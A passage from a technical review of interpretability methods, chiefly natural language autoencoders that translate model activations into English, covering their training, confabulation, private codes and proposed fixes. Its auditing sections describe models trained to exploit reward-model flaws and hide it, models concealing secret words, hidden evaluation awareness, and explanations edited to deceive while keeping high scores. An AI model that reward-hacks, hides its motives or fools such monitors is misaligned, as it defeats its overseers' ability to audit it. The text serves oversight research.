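To test whether latents have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four of its latents for each direction. They interpret many SAE latents as combinations of more basic concepts. As in the dog example, combining concepts makes the representation sparser because one active latent replaces several.

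The results are good evidence against treating any one dictionary as a complete list, but weaker evidence that the meta-SAE's parts are more basic. The meta-SAE reconstructs only the directions, and Leask and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the parts separately. The meta-SAE is also a sparse code, so it has the same biases towards splitting and absorption as any other.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

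Researchers often use only the latents that seem relevant to a task, but when they search through thousands, some can seem relevant by chance. If none of an SAE's 32,768 latents were related to the task, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about 1,640. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant latents among those selected.

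The method gives each latent a fake copy, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same averages and correlations as the real latents, but they are generated without looking at the labels, so they contain no extra information about the task. Enkhbayar then trains one classifier on the latents and knockoffs together and computes

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

For an irrelevant latent, W should be negative as often as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have W at or above t. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, one selects all latents with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

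(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The test needs more examples than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

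He concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't establish the second claim, because a relevant latent can fail it when the sample is too small or other latents carry the same information. He also regards the latents with the most negative W as misleading, although under the method, irrelevant latents should have negative values about half the time.

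The guarantee is only approximate here because it requires knockoffs that match the latents' full distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which includes negative values, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The 10% is also an average over repeated experiments, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false discoveries. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training data.

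Knockoffs guard against picking latents by luck, and they would improve many studies that choose the best few latents out of thousands. But passing means only that a latent helps predict the label, not that the model uses it. A latent from a random transformer could also pass if it responded to the word "terrible".

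## Natural language autoencoders: text as the compressed code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation as a passage of English, whereas the codes examined so far are lists of numbers whose meanings someone has to work out afterwards. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and tested it on three Claude models. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed nearly the same design and published it in March 2026 as *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

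English sentences are easier to read and believe than a list of active latents, but the training includes no check of whether they are true.

### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target, the model whose activations the NLA describes. The target stays frozen. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h, suitably scaled, replaces the embedding of a placeholder token. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that h came from. It receives z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. Every activation is scaled to length one, so an NLA describes only its direction.

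Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because a plain copy of the target has not been trained to read a mid-layer activation in place of a token and writes nonsense about it. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and wrote summaries of the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the target represented.

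The second stage trains the two models together. Each step goes as follows:

1. Collect a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each activation.
3. Give each explanation the reward r = −‖h − ĥ‖², and adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by one step of ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.

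The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of discrete words, and gradients cannot pass back through them. If four explanations of one activation have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, so training makes the first explanation more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two about the same. A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from how it wrote after the warm start.

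The reward does not require readable text, and the verbalizers write English because of the warm start and the penalty. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while explained variance kept rising.

Explained variance grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Chalnev worked on a smaller scale, using the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and fine-tuning both models with LoRA. His warm start used about 50,000 examples of questions about activations and predictions of nearby tokens.

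A long explanation isn't necessarily a more compact code than a list of latents. At a typical cross-entropy of 2 nats per token, 500 tokens of text hold about 1,400 bits, about as many as the GPT-2 SAE's code in the earlier calculation. The text can therefore carry a lot of information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss.

### Do the explanations carry information?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first built five evaluations in which they could predict something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation makes it clear. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of its performance came from the warm start. This NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but the best scores on four of the five evaluations.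 The comparison is loose because the targets differ, but explained variance is evidently a poor way to rank NLAs for different models.

The five evaluations show that explanations contain information about the activation or its text, but they don't show that an NLA is a good way to get that information. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that linear probes classified activations better than Chalnev's explanations did.

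Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next tested for hidden codes, in which the two models pass information through something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, and ran the reconstructor on the result. Explained variance fell only slightly, and this drop didn't grow with training. Explained variance fell much more when they shortened explanations to two or three sentences or rewrote them to remove contradictions. They regard this as expected, since both changes remove information.

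The tests make a code based on punctuation, word order or the choice of English synonyms unlikely, but they are less informative about a code in the content of the text. If the verbalizer always writes the name of one king when the text is about another, a paraphrase or a French translation will keep the wrong name, and the reconstructor can still use it. Removing claims that contradict each other made the reconstruction worse, even though at least one claim in each contradiction must be false.

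Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations with the SAE latents active on the same text and generally found strong agreement. The comparison is imprecise because the explanations make more specific claims than most latents can confirm. For example, a latent for Korean history is consistent with an explanation that names a Korean king, even if it names the wrong one.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

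The most direct evidence of a causal effect comes from edited explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor then produced one activation from the original explanation and one from the edited version, and they added the difference, Δ, to the model's own activation at the line break:

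h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the strength of the edit. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the remaining completions were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

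A vector built from text about mice might only make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The system prompt tells Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, the user asks for an odd number, and the model nearly always gives an even one without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and it always answered with a number. However, the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

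Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the model as expected. They are weaker evidence about the verbalizer, because a researcher could write one text about a rabbit and another about a mouse without looking at any activation, and the difference between their reconstructions might steer the model just as well. Comparing this with the original steering results would show how much the verbalizer's description of the activation contributes. A strength of 0.5 also adds a vector half as long as the activation, which may produce values that never occur in the model's normal operation.

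### Uses in auditing

Anthropic used NLAs to look for problems in Claude models before release, and in the published cases the researchers checked their findings by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, the model ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported 491. The explanations suggested it had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

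It is harder to check whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of destructive coding, explanations showed signs of this in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a set of programming problems and under 1% on real conversations. The percentages also changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness of a test. They treat the percentages as relative, because a transcript counts as showing awareness if any one of 50 sampled explanations mentions a test.

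NLAs have also been tested in a version of the stricter comparison that SAEs need, in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it does this. An automated auditor that had an NLA but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

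We can't tell from this result how much of the answer came from the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, and its own weights also contained what that model had learned about the flaws. This hardly matters to an auditor, since either source reveals the secret, but it does matter for judging whether an explanation describes the particular activation it is meant to explain.

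In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested an NLA on models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Because the word is known, false explanations can be detected. They gave the NLA the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results on models not used for that training.

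### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the text is about Korean historical records, and the explanation wrongly claims it refers to a particular chronicle. Such errors, which researchers call confabulations, usually stay close to the text's subject. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details.

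Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes. They also trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. However, activations at neighbouring tokens have much in common, so mistakes can recur too.

They found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained new NLAs for three open models and found that the share rose. They used a language model to split each explanation into separate claims and compare these with the text. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the figure was 76% to 93%.

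These explanations were still useful. A language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how a false explanation can be useful. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation lists Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the passage is about somebody's real name, and two of the surnames resemble Grizzell.

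Lek and colleagues' percentages probably overstate the problem in one respect, because their judge compares claims with the text before the activation. It would count "the model plans to rhyme with rabbit" as unsupported even if it were true. NLAs are meant to describe what the model is about to do, but the judge penalizes explanations that do this. The percentages measure whether claims match the text, which is easier to check than whether they match what the model represents.

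### Why a good reconstruction does not verify each sentence

The reward applies to the explanation as a whole, which allows false explanations to produce perfect reconstructions. In a simple example, adapted from one that Lek and colleagues use for another purpose, there are only four activations, all equally common: east (1, 0), west (−1, 0), north (0, 1) and south (0, −1). A verbalizer writes "north" for east, "east" for north, "south" for west and "west" for south. Every explanation is false, but the reconstructor trains on these explanations, so it learns to return (1, 0) when it reads "north", and the squared error is always zero.

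Now suppose the verbalizer writes "east or west" when the activation is east. This is true and rules out half the possibilities. The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length one. If it returns east, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it returns north, the error is 2 either way. The best average error with no explanation is also 2, so this true but incomplete statement scores no better than no explanation, even though a consistent falsehood gets a perfect score.

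Real explanations contain many claims, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to judge any single claim.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each claim with a false alternative instead. He scores a reconstruction as

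r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. He calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers r̃ by more than a threshold. On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the explanations scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the figures were 4.2% and 1.6%.

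Dingeto acknowledges that the test misses a lot. In a control with topics that the activation was known to contain, it detected only 28% of them, so the 2% is a lower bound. He also found that probes recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the general subject. Many of the details in the explanations may not be in the activation, in which case they are the verbalizer's guesses.

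Together, false details can still help reconstruct the activation. In an informal, unreviewed experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the text. Replacing all of them with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.22, compared with 0.07 for changing the topics and style. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Dingeto's result. An explanation may contain several wrong names that all suggest the same sort of text, and changing one leaves the others in place. Similarly, ablating one of two duplicate signals in the toy model had no effect because the other remained.

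Dingeto looked for wording that was false but useful to the reconstructor. He filled fixed story and marketplace templates with known details and trained small NLAs on the activations of a model that read the resulting texts. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false details, which he calls private codes. In one case, the detail appeared in the text after the position the activation was taken from, so the activation could not have contained it.

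To check that these were conventions between the two models, he scored the same explanations with a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims among the coded details fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. This is a better test for hidden codes than paraphrasing, because a new reconstructor can use only the ordinary meaning of the words. But the codes arose with small models and very uniform text, so they may be rarer in a large NLA that describes varied text.

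### Starting from false summaries

The warm start sets the initial form of the verbalizer's explanations. An initialisation study that Lek and colleagues cite varied the warm start to test how much the final explanations depend on it. When Claude ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, since it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

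False descriptions of the text were much harder to remove. In another run, Claude was told to make every statement in its summaries false. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached an explained variance of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after an ordinary warm start. A judge gave its claims an average truth score of 0.7%. The ordinary NLA's score fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

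So two NLAs can reconstruct activations almost equally well when one is about ten times as truthful as the other. In the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. An NLA that learned only from the part of each summary about the last token reached an explained variance of 0.67. The study used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and both of its NLAs were much less truthful than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6. It still shows that an explained variance of 0.7 does not guarantee even moderately accurate text.

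### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the problem would remain even if every statement about the text were true. They distinguish clauses that identify an activation from clauses that characterise it by describing what it does in the model. Their example explanation is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first clause. If so, one could delete the second or replace it with a false account of the state's purpose without changing the score.

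Chalnev's results fit this distinction. His explanations were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he concluded that this mostly confirmed the round trip worked and gave little evidence of whether the explanations were good.

Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret Anthropic's evidence. The deletion experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing. They accept that the edited explanations show that a state causally affects the output. But changing "reward" to "penalty" may have the same effect as changing the instructions in the prompt, which doesn't establish that the state is a belief. Similarly, the tests of evaluation awareness show that some state differs between tests and real use. That state could represent that the prompt looks artificial, since such a state would respond to most of the same manipulations.

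Anthropic advises treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them in other ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour, such as answering in Russian, but is hardest in the cases where auditors need it most, because nobody can look up whether a released model has a hidden goal. They propose that NLA reports separate identifying clauses from characterising ones, state the known rate of confabulation, and mark each characterisation as a hypothesis until an intervention on the model supports it.

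They suggest that the reconstructor could make this checking easy. One edits the characterising clause and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, one steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares the model's behaviour with the behaviour the clause implies. The first step is a sensible filter, but the second has the same weakness as the rhyme experiment, because the steering direction depends on what the reconstructor has learned to do with the new words. An intervention that doesn't rely on the reconstructor, such as patching in activations from a different prompt, would be a more independent check.

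### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues propose a repair called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. The reward measures how much the explanation helps, summed over many noise levels. In the example with four directions, suppose the activation is east and the noisy copy lies halfway between east and north. The explanation "east or west" now helps, because it rules out north. Overall, it earns about log 2, or 0.69 nats, more than an empty explanation, as expected from halving the number of possibilities.

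They compared it with the standard reward on three models. The table also includes Anthropic's released NLAs where they exist. The first three numeric columns give the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support, and the last two give accuracy on questions about the text.

| Model | Unsupported, released | Unsupported, standard | Unsupported, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
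|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations are about as informative and clearly less false, but most of their claims still lack support. The improvement comes mainly from preventing false claims from increasing during training, and it largely leaves the warm start's errors in place. The new reward also doesn't penalize consistent falsehoods. A verbalizer that always writes "north" for east would still get the full reward, since the reconstructor can learn this convention as easily as before. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still reward unsupported wording.

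A more obvious fix is to reward true statements directly. The unreviewed experiment on Qwen3.6-27B added a reward term for the share of an explanation's names and numbers that also appear in the text. Over 800 further steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while explained variance stayed at about 0.42. The rise is weak evidence that the explanations became more truthful, because training optimized this score directly and the check only matches strings. Rewarding agreement with the text also encourages the verbalizer to guess what the text contained instead of describing what the activation holds, and the score wouldn't reveal this. Lek and colleagues avoided using the text in their reward for this reason.

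### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but the share of grounded claims didn't increase. He therefore changed the target model itself. His method, RECAP, is a form of decodability supervision. It picks out certain content in advance, such as whether each of 64 words occurred recently in the text, and adds linear classifiers that have to read this content from the model's activations during training. The model minimises

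L = L_LM + w · L_heads

where L_LM is its usual language-modelling loss, L_heads is the classifiers' loss and w sets their weight. This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. The classifiers work directly on the activation, so there is no text in which a private code could develop.

In the template setting, new NLAs trained on such a model stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, with no private codes, and the model's loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The results on the pretrained Pythia-160M were less complete:

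| | Ordinary training | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chosen words with a new probe (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of words stated by the verbalizer that were in the text | 0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Separating the verbalizer's true claims from false ones with a probe (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after someone edits the explanation to lie without lowering its score | 0.51 | 0.95 |

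The added loss was 0.010 nats for 64 words, which could be chance, and 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words, which is substantial. The verbalizer still got more than half of its words wrong, although the probe shows that the information was there. Dingeto concludes that one should use the verbalizer to propose claims and a probe to check them.

The last row of the table is the most useful for oversight. An explanation edited to deceive can keep a high reconstruction score, but edits to the text don't affect a probe on the activation. This protection covers only the chosen content, since for other words the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one.

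RECAP also requires access to the model's training, and if training continues without the classifiers, the content becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps. Readable content may also have little effect on the model's output. When Dingeto patched the activations, the output barely changed, so the probe was reading information that the model stored but hardly used.

If one already knows which content to protect, a probe can read it without an English explanation. An NLA is attractive mainly because it can reveal things nobody thought to ask about, such as the Russian in an English conversation, for which one could not have trained a classifier in advance.
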